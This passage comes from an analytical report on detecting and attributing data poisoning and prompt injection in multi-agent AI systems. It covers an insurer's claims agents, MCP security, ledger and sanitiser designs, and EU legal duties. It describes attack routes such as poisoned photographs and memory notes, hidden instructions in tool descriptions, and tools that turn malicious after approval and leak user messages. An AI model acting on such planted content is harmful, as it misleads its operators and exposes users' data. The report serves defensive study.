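Robust aggregation limits the effect of outlying updates when several participants train a shared model, and Local Outlier Factor flags items unusually isolated from their neighbours. Neither was designed to trace messages between agents. The blockchain result is hard to interpret because a log cannot detect poison by itself, and Kumar does not describe the detector that must have produced the 74.2%.

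It is also unclear what attribution accuracy measures. If every message carries a valid signature, the server can identify the sender without error, so the measure must involve a harder task, such as finding the first agent affected. Removing the fingerprint cut attribution accuracy by 41%, which suggests that the simulated attacks often changed an agent's model or data. If so, the server would have much less evidence when an unchanged agent passes on a poisoned photograph.

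### Missing details in the experiment

Kumar does not name a dataset or report the share of messages that were poisoned, the number of runs or any error bars. A detection rate of 98.5% could mean the server caught 64 of 65 attacks, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 99.7%. It could also come from thousands of attacks, which would give a much narrower interval.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that limits what a stored memory may authorise according to where the memory came from. In a test with the memory system Mem0, attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none of 96 with it. The reported confidence interval for the second result is 0% to 3.8%, so a small failure rate remains possible.

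Kumar's alarm threshold, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean reconstruction error, also needs explaining. If errors on clean messages followed a normal distribution, 6.7% of them would exceed this threshold, but the reported false-positive rate is 2.6%. That rate would correspond to a threshold of about 1.94 standard deviations.

Both numbers could still be right. Reconstruction errors may not be normally distributed, and the share above this threshold could in principle be anything from zero to 31%. Kumar might also have calculated the standard deviation from a mixture of clean and poisoned messages, which would probably raise the threshold, or counted false alarms per run instead of per message. A plot of the errors on clean messages would settle the question.

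The experiment did not include an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could write in an ordinary style and send messages at the usual rate. The false company policies in Ahad and colleagues' study already worked this way.

### How many accusations would be right?

Even if Kumar's rates are accurate, most alarms could be false. Suppose the insurer's agents exchange 100,000 messages.

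| Poisoned messages | Poisoned messages caught | Clean messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,850 | 2,340 | 81% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 985 | 2,574 | 28% |
| 100 (0.1%) | About 99 | 2,597 | 3.7% |

If the false-positive rate were 6.7%, precision would fall to 13% when 1% of messages were poisoned.

An alarm becomes an accusation when the server quarantines the sender or names it in an incident report. At a false-positive rate of 2.6%, an honest agent that sent 100 messages would have a 93% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming independent alarms. Accurate attribution would not prevent these false accusations, because no agent poisoned the messages.

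The insurer could require a second test before accusing anyone. If 1% of messages were poisoned, and the second test had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, precision would rise from 28% to about 94%. Running the same detector again would not do this, because an unusual but unpoisoned photograph would probably trigger it both times. A counterfactual test would be better because it measures whether the message changed the outcome.

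The response should also depend on how strong the evidence is. Holding one payment for an hour after a single alarm would do little harm if the alarm were false, but suspending a garage or shutting down the vision agent would do much more. Kumar does not specify whether the server quarantines a message, an agent or both.

### A valid signature on a poisoned photograph

In the Northside case, the vision agent accurately describes the claimant's false quote and signs its message. The signature is valid, the agent's model has not changed, and the message looks like thousands of others. Kumar's ledger would correctly show that the vision agent sent the description, but the signature would not show whether the claim was true or that the claimant had invented the quote.

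Kumar's "source nodes" appear to be agents. As described, the framework's server signs and records data uploads along with other events, so the insurer could extend the framework by giving each claimant and garage a key. But in the published workflow only agents register keys, and the prototype had no outside suppliers. The 97.4% is therefore not evidence that the system can identify the supplier of a poisoned image.

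The data hash in the fingerprint might help if it covered each incoming file and the insurer kept the originals. An investigator could then match the vision agent's message to a particular photograph and look up who uploaded it. Kumar does not specify which data the hash covers, or how the server would check that an agent reported its state truthfully.

A signature also cannot show that the sender had the authority to make a decision. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026), a study of protocols for communication between agents, separates authentication from authority. In one of its examples, a payment service returns an approval status through a properly authenticated exchange but has no authority over that payment. For the insurer, the equivalent rule would be that a claimant's photograph can be evidence of damage but cannot change the inspection policy, whoever signs the message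 describing the photograph.

### What MCP provides and what Kumar adds

Kumar describes MCP as a standard for "structured, secure exchanges" and cites a 2024 Google DeepMind report, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, by Hou, Zhang and Liang. The survey with that title is by Hou, Zhao and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (2025). It lists security among the areas where MCP still lacked comprehensive solutions, so it gives little support to Kumar's description. Kumar also uses the initials MCP for a "Mitigation, Control, and Proof" server, which makes it harder to tell the standard from the new design.

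An MCP server normally offers tools or data to an AI application. The prototype's server instead sat between all of the system's agents and assessed their messages. It ran as a separate web service with its own database, and Kumar does not specify which parts of MCP it used.

| Function | MCP | Kumar's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Common format for finding and calling tools | Yes | None |
| Identity | Optional authorisation | A registered key for each agent |
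| Signed messages | Not built in | Yes |
| Tamper-evident log | No | Merkle-tree ledger |
| Check on the model's state | No | Fingerprint |
| Detection of poisoned data | No | Autoencoder |
| Named supplier for each file | No | Not described |

According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the protocol cannot enforce encryption or check whether a message is intact. Developers can add signatures to messages. They also have to design their own audit logs, and many record very little or nothing. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites research that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication.

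A major revision in July 2026 changed some of these details. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), MCP no longer has its own sessions, and its logging feature is being phased out. Developers can instead use OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does, and the revision documents how to pass a trace identifier between calls. Clients should identify themselves in each request, but these identities are self-reported. None of the listed changes adds signed messages or a tamper-evident log.

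Removing sessions could still help investigators slightly. In its release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recommends that servers needing to keep information between calls give the model an explicit reference, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If the insurer logs the arguments of each call, its log will contain the reference that links the calls.

### Risks of the central server

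A central server lets the insurer apply the same rules to every agent and keep one ordered record. Errico and colleagues recommend a similar gateway for MCP because it provides a single point of enforcement. However, if the server fails, the agents must either stop working or communicate without its checks.

Someone who took over the server could drop messages, leave events out of the ledger or quarantine an honest agent. If each agent kept its own signing key, the intruder could not forge new messages in that agent's name. But Kumar does not describe sending the ledger's roots to anyone outside, so the intruder or the insurer could delete entries and rebuild the tree.

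An attacker might also use the detector against an honest agent without taking over the server. For example, a claimant could upload a very unusual but harmless picture so that the vision agent's description triggers an alarm. If the server then isolated the agent, one upload could delay everyone's claims.

The server also collects customers' photographs, medical details and payment records in one place, or at least has access to them in transit. Kumar acknowledges that privacy, energy use and the growth of the ledger remain problems, and suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The prototype did not include these proofs.

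### Poisoned tool descriptions

A tool's description can also contain poison, a route that Kumar's three attack scenarios do not include. Suppose the insurer connects its approval agent to an outside tool that looks up car part prices, and the tool's description states that quotes from Northside already include an inspection. The agent could read this while choosing a tool and skip the inspection, even if it never calls that tool.

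Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, distinguish several forms of this attack:

- hidden instructions in the description
- extra fields in the list of inputs that a tool accepts
- instructions in the tool's results
- a malicious tool that copies a trusted tool's name.

The cited benchmark, MCPTox, covers 45 real MCP servers and contains 1,312 malicious test cases. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, a 2024 model, so this figure does not show how newer models would perform.

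A supplier can also change a description after the insurer has approved it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server had a harmless description at installation but switched to a malicious one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages, although the WhatsApp server was genuine. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), lists users' explicit consent as a key principle, but the NSA warns that approved servers can often change what they do without new approval.

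Labels that tools supply about themselves, such as an MCP tool's declaration that it only reads data, are weak protection. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that an untrusted server can supply false labels, and that a guarantee requires a control such as a sandbox or a network restriction. A listing in the official registry is not a sign of safety either. Errico and colleagues point out that a publisher only has to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain to get one.

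A signed ledger would help the insurer show what the tool's supplier had sent, provided it saved the full description each time. To catch a change before it caused harm, the insurer could store a hash of the approved description and block the tool if the hash no longer matched. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) applies this idea to "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular tasks. Reviewers approve each skill, and a checker compares it with the approved record before the agent loads it. On 1,079 skills, accuracy was 95.1% for skills that changed after approval and 100% for local tampering. The hash cannot reveal poison that the reviewers missed.

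### Syed and colleagues' sanitising agents

Syed and colleagues designed their framework to stop prompt injection. It adds three checking agents around a main model, and its record of sources could also help trace poisoned data.

The text sanitiser divides incoming text into short pieces, estimates whether each contains an attempt to override instructions, and gives it a trust score. It then removes or rewrites suspicious pieces. The image sanitiser reads any words in the image, examines its metadata and looks for unusual patches. It blurs or hides patches with low trust scores.

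The system checks the text again just before the main model reads it and tries to limit the model's attention to low-trust material. An output validator then looks for broken rules, leaked secrets and signs that untrusted material strongly influenced the answer. If it finds a problem, it can make the model try again with tighter limits.

A shared ledger records each item's type (text or image), source, trust score and influence as it passes between agents. It covers individual pieces of text and patches of an image, so an investigator might be able to see which part of a photograph caused concern. The design also requires agent memory to keep these trust labels, so a warning about a claimant's quote could still be attached when an agent later retrieves it.

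The reported results are promising but hard to check. The framework reached 94% "detection accuracy", against 66% for safety fine-tuning, 61% for filtering outputs and 52% for keyword filtering. "Trust leakage", a measure of how much untrusted material affects the answer, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. On harmless tasks, the framework retained 96% of the original accuracy, compared with 94% for a single vision-language model.

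Syed and colleagues do not name the test data or give its size, the share of malicious inputs, the number of runs or a false-positive rate. Without the false-positive rate, readers cannot calculate precision, the share of flagged inputs that are malicious. On a test with equal numbers of clean and malicious inputs, 94% accuracy could mean that the system caught 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of clean inputs. If 1% of inputs were malicious, its precision would then be about 14%. The same accuracy could mean that the system caught 88% of attacks and flagged no clean inputs, which would make its precision 100%.

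Another problem is that the measure of influence relies on the model's attention patterns or gradients, and OpenAI's interface does not show either to outside users. The prototype uses that interface to reach GPT-4o-mini, one of its main models, and Syed and colleagues do not specify which model produced the leakage results. Even with full access to the model, they would need a counterfactual test to confirm that the suspicious material had caused the answer. *TRACER* (2026), a system that links the claims of multi-modal agents to evidence, has a similar limit. It can check whether the cited evidence supports a claim, but not whether the model used that evidence.

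In the Northside case, the image sanitiser could read the false line in the photographed quote. But the line looks like an ordinary business statement, so a classifier trained to find attempts to override instructions might give it a high trust score. A photograph edited to show six dents instead of two would contain no suspicious words.

The ledger would be weak evidence in a dispute. Its entries store the type of source, such as a user or a tool, but Syed and colleagues do not describe a field for the particular claimant or garage. The prototype keeps the ledger in an in-memory database under a session identifier, and they do not describe signatures or other protection against later changes. The ledger stores a short hash of the content instead of the content, so if the insurer kept only the cleaned photograph, nobody could later examine what the sanitiser had blurred.

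Syed and colleagues list "provable safety" among the framework's properties and say that malicious instructions cannot spread between agents. They give no proof, and a detector with 94% accuracy makes mistakes.

### How the two designs divide the work

| Task | Kumar | Syed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detect poison | Flags unusual messages; 98.5% detection and 2.6% false positives on unnamed data | Scores text and image patches; 94% accuracy on unnamed data, with no false-positive rate |
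| Limit damage | Alerts and quarantine; no measure of harm prevented | Removes content, limits its influence and checks outputs; trust leakage fell from 0.24 to 0.07 |
| Attribute harm | Names a source node, apparently an agent; 97.4% accuracy, not defined | Estimates the influence of pieces and patches; no test of whether it finds the cause |
| Prove it to outsiders | Signed ledger; no reported tampering test | Ledger with no described protection; no test |

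Kumar's main contribution is tying the alarm, the sender's identity and state, and the audit record to the same signed message, so an investigator would not have to match three separate logs by time. Syed and colleagues contribute checks before and after the model runs, and records for individual patches of an image. An insurer could combine the two designs by storing the patch-level records in a signed ledger, but it would still have to add the supplier's identity and keep the original files.

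### Later joined designs

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly why signatures need a second record. It studies instructions hidden in the logo of an email signature. A tool decodes the hidden text, and an agent may then treat it as trusted output from another agent.

One design treats any content a tool decodes from an image as untrusted, so it does not have to recognise an attack. The software layer that handles MCP calls gives the content a signed label and keeps its own ledger of what each later result depends on. Before a sensitive tool runs, the layer traces these dependencies and blocks the call if it finds untrusted content.

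In a test of 24 attacks, all succeeded without a defence. Keyword and pattern filters each let through 15, and the new design let through none. A simpler system of unsigned labels also stopped all 24, so the main test does not show that signatures were necessary.

Further tests did show what the signed labels and the ledger each contribute. A compromised agent took a validly signed "trusted" label from an unrelated tool and presented it with a harmful request. A checker that relied on the label allowed the request, while the ledger blocked it because the untrusted content had already entered the agent's context. The design needs signatures as well as the ledger, because without them a remote checker with no access to the ledger could accept a forged label.

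It also depends on a trusted central layer, as Kumar's does. Every sensitive call must pass through that layer, and the operator must register every tool that can decode hidden content. If an agent rewrites the instruction and sends it through an unmonitored channel, the ledger can no longer trace it. The strict rule also blocked legitimate work, so the system completed only 67% of legitimate tasks. Yocam and colleagues raised this to 100% by adding an audited way to clear particular content. The insurer would have to clear content often, as it would with the untrusted notes in its memory.

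*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes checking an agent's memories against a ledger of actions that the system carried out. If a false note stated that Northside's car had already passed a second inspection, the agent would find no such inspection in the ledger and would not rely on the note. This check would not catch a false claim that no inspection was required, because that is a claim about policy. The ledger is also only as reliable as the software that writes it, and the design assumes that an attacker cannot change that software.

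Liu, Gai and colleagues ran the most detailed attribution test, using 975 pairs of tasks that were identical except for one malicious change by a legitimate participant. They ran the tasks with three agent protocols, none of which was MCP, and compared how well an investigator could identify the responsible agent from the protocols' ordinary logs and from records that linked each agent's selection, messages, decisions and effects. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29.7% with the ordinary logs and 95.5% with the linked records. With one protocol, the ordinary logs scored zero because they did not connect a result to the agent that later used it.

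Liu, Gai and colleagues also tested a guard that checked whether each message had the authority to affect the next decision. On 195 pairs of financial tasks, it reduced the average rate of initial attack success from 86.1% to 53.8%. Among attacks that initially succeeded, the share that affected the task's outcome fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. The average task completion rate fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%, and for one combination of protocol and attack it fell to 76.7%.

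These results are better evidence than Kumar's that linked records help identify a responsible agent, because the comparison used the same attacks and changed only the records. But the culprit was always an agent with an identity in the system. In the Northside case, the linked records might lead an investigator to the vision agent's message, but the insurer would still need the upload record to identify the claimant.

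## What laws and standards require

The law may not require an insurer to keep the upload record that would link a poisoned photograph to a claimant. Most of the record-keeping and security duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, can also be high-risk.

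The insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, which the law firm Taylor Wessing includes in its guide to deployers' duties. A system that settles car-damage claims therefore probably falls outside the high-risk rules. But if the insurer also used its four agents to price health cover from customers' documents and photographs, that use would be high-risk.

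The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds and uses its own agents is both a provider and a deployer.

### Dates and older systems

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

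The rules apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An insurer that launched its pricing system in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Poisoned memory can change what a system does without changing its design, so an attack would probably not end the exemption.

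### What the Act requires against poisoning

The European Commission's *Article 10* text sets data-governance rules for training, validation and testing data. The provider has to address the origin of the data and how it collected them, and the data must be as free of errors as possible. These rules would cover the photographs the insurer uses for fine-tuning. The article does not mention retrieved documents or an agent's saved notes. It also doesn't specify whether "origin" means the supplier of each photograph or a general description of the dataset.

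The security rules are broader. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The text does not list retrieval collections or agent memory.

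A regulator could still apply the general rule to a poisoned memory, though the insurer might reply that the claimant was authorised to upload a photograph and exploited no vulnerability in the software. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. An agent that saves its own mistaken payments as precedents resembles such a loop, but the rule is about biased outputs, and it is unclear whether saving notes counts as learning.

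Deployers have a weaker duty towards incoming data. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative, but a forged photograph of a dented door could meet both requirements.

### Logs, and who must keep them

The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not require other systems' logs to name a supplier or be protected against tampering.

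Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) sets this duty for providers, and Article 26 sets it for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial-services law requires, and that law may set a longer period.

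Six months is a short time to keep logs when poisoned data can stay in a system's memory for longer. If the false quote arrived on 14 January, an insurer that kept logs for only the minimum period could delete the entry on 14 July, possibly before making the payment that the quote led to. A regulator might well decide that a system with a year-long memory should keep its logs for at least a year. The upload website may also be separate from the AI system, in which case its records might not count as the system's logs.

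A retention policy is not enough either. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have one but often cannot show that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Do immutable logs satisfy Article 13?

Article 13 mainly covers what a provider must tell deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a system that deployers can understand and instructions for using it. It mentions logs only once, to require that the instructions describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret them. Kumar claims that immutable logs "enable Article 13 compliance", but even a perfect log would not meet the requirement without that description, and immutability may not be needed if the instructions are good.

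Kumar's ledger would be more useful for Article 12, although Article 12 does not require immutability. Article 13 helps with poisoning in another way, by requiring the instructions to state what level of cybersecurity the provider tested and any known circumstances that could reduce it. If the provider had never tested the system with poisoned memory, a buyer could reasonably ask why the instructions did not mention that.

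### What missing records may cost in court

The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives companies a stronger financial reason to keep records. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and does not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It covers products first sold or used after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, an injured person in a country that misses the deadline would generally have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

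The directive would not help the insurer recover its €2,400, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. But suppose a software company sells a version of the claims system that also tells drivers whether a damaged car is safe to drive. A poisoned note causes it to classify a car with broken steering as safe, and the driver is hurt.

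The driver would first have to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with limits to protect trade secrets. The driver would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but several presumptions can help.

| What the driver establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
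| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The second presumption applies, for example, to a product that lacks legally required logging functions, according to the directive's introductory text. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a court could therefore presume that a high-risk system is defective if it cannot keep the logs Article 12 requires.

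If the company had lawfully deleted its logs after six months, it might not have breached the duty to disclose, which covers only evidence it still has. But it would then have little evidence to rebut the last presumption. The driver normally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and the right usually expires ten years after the product first went on sale. A company that kept logs only for the AI Act's minimum period could easily face a claim after deleting them.

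The company also could not reduce what it owes the driver by showing that an attacker contributed to the harm. It could try to recover the money from the attacker, but it would need to know who supplied the poisoned data.

### A cause is not the same as legal liability

If the approval agent pays a claim when a photograph is in its prompt and refuses when the photograph is removed, the photograph affected the decision. Establishing that the claimant committed fraud also requires evidence of intent, because the claimant might have passed on a false quote in good faith. Nor does the photograph's effect on the decision establish that a garage broke its contract.

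Records of human approval have the same limit. In one of Zhao's examples, a log contains a confirmation under an employee's account before an email is sent. The log is evidence that the interface recorded a confirmation, but it does not prove what the employee understood or who is legally responsible. The insurer would face this problem if an employee had clicked "accept" on the false note about Northside.

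A court can also find a defendant liable without a technical finding of cause. In the steering case, it could presume both the defect and the causal link although no investigator had traced the note. The directive covers only defective products, so national law governs negligence claims. The European Commission proposed common rules on evidence for such claims involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

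### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data. The AI Act does not override this right, and data-protection law takes precedence over the Act's rules on keeping logs. An append-only log makes erasure difficult because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes.

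The usual solution is to log only a hash of each photograph and store the photograph elsewhere. The insurer can then erase the photograph, and the log will still pass its checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder encrypts its events, so destroying an event's key would have a similar effect.

A hash can still be personal data if the insurer can link it to someone, for example through a claim number in the same entry. Some hashes are also easy to reverse by guessing. An eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes. Adding a long secret random value before hashing prevents such guessing, provided the insurer erases the secret along with the data.

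Erasing data properly also destroys evidence. Once the insurer has deleted both the photograph and the secret value, nobody can use the hash to check a garage's copy. The photograph's caption, its embedding, notes based on it and any model trained on it may still remain. To find them, the insurer would need the same records of what was derived from the photograph as it would need to quarantine poisoned data.

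The GDPR allows a company to keep data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation, so a claimant who had planted a false photograph might not be able to use an erasure request to destroy the evidence. But the insurer would not know in advance which photographs it would need, and the possibility of a dispute would not justify keeping every customer's photographs forever. The insurer would have to set a retention period and defend it. Kumar lists GDPR compliance among the benefits of the immutable ledger but does not explain how anyone would erase data.

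### Voluntary guidance and standards

Four widely used documents cover poisoning or data management in more detail than the AI Act does. None is legally binding by itself.

| Document | What it contains on poisoning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Definitions, attacks and defences, including published hashes that let users check downloaded training data | Voluntary guidance |
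| OWASP's list for agents | Advice on memory and context poisoning, such as checking what agents write, recording sources and keeping snapshots for recovery | Voluntary guidance |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attackers' techniques, including poisoned training data, retrieval collections and agent memory, with defences | Voluntary reference |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI risks, with controls for data provenance, event logs and suppliers | Voluntary standard, with certification available |

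A contract can make any of these standards binding. The insurer could require its software supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or to test against the OWASP list. The certificate would be evidence of how the supplier manages AI, but not of whether a particular agent resists poisoned memory. It also does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act, because that presumption requires harmonised European standards.

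Kumar equates the ledger with the controls in clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001. That clause requires an organisation to plan its operations and carry out risk and impact assessments. The ledger could supply evidence for that work but could not replace it.

The documents also leave gaps. The AIMS draft's minimum log fields omit the details that determine an action's effect, which operators should log according to OWASP's entry on tool misuse. Zhao points out that even a "MUST" in the AIMS draft creates no legal duty. A newer NIST draft, AI 300-1, covers the documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it would not yet help the insurer document how its agents share memory.

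Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against their catalogue of threats. OWASP's agentic work ranked first with 65.3% coverage, but they also report that no framework covered most of any category. Both can be true if the three-point scale runs from 1 to 3 and they divided the average score by 3 to get the percentage. A framework that covered nothing would then get 33%, and OWASP's average of about 1.96 would be only 48% of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

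### Duties in the claims example

If the insurer used its agents for high-risk health pricing, the duties would fall as follows.

| Participant | Main duties under the AI Act | Other possible liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the vision model | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get | As the maker of a defective component |
| Provider of the whole system | Govern training data, build in logging, write instructions, protect against poisoning and keep logs it controls | As the manufacturer, if a defect injures someone |
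| Insurer as deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, check the relevance of inputs it controls, keep logs and report serious incidents | For its use of customers' data |
| Claimant or garage | None specifically for supplying data | For fraud, negligence or breach of contract |

The car-claims system is probably not high-risk, so most of the middle column would not apply to it. If the vision model is general-purpose, its developer has had separate duties since August 2025.

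The written agreement in the first row matters for tracing because the insurer may need the developer's help to investigate a backdoor. The July amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty. Publishers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of open general-purpose models are not. The European Union regulation also requires a system's original provider to share documentation, known failures and access for testing with a company that turns the system into a high-risk one. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out such a change in advance.

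The rule on written agreements covers suppliers of models, tools, services and components, but does not mention suppliers of data. A labelling contractor might count as supplying a service, but a garage that sends in photographs probably would not. The insurer would therefore have to set duties for data suppliers itself. It could require garages to sign each upload and keep the original files for several years, and its policies could similarly require customers to keep their original photographs.
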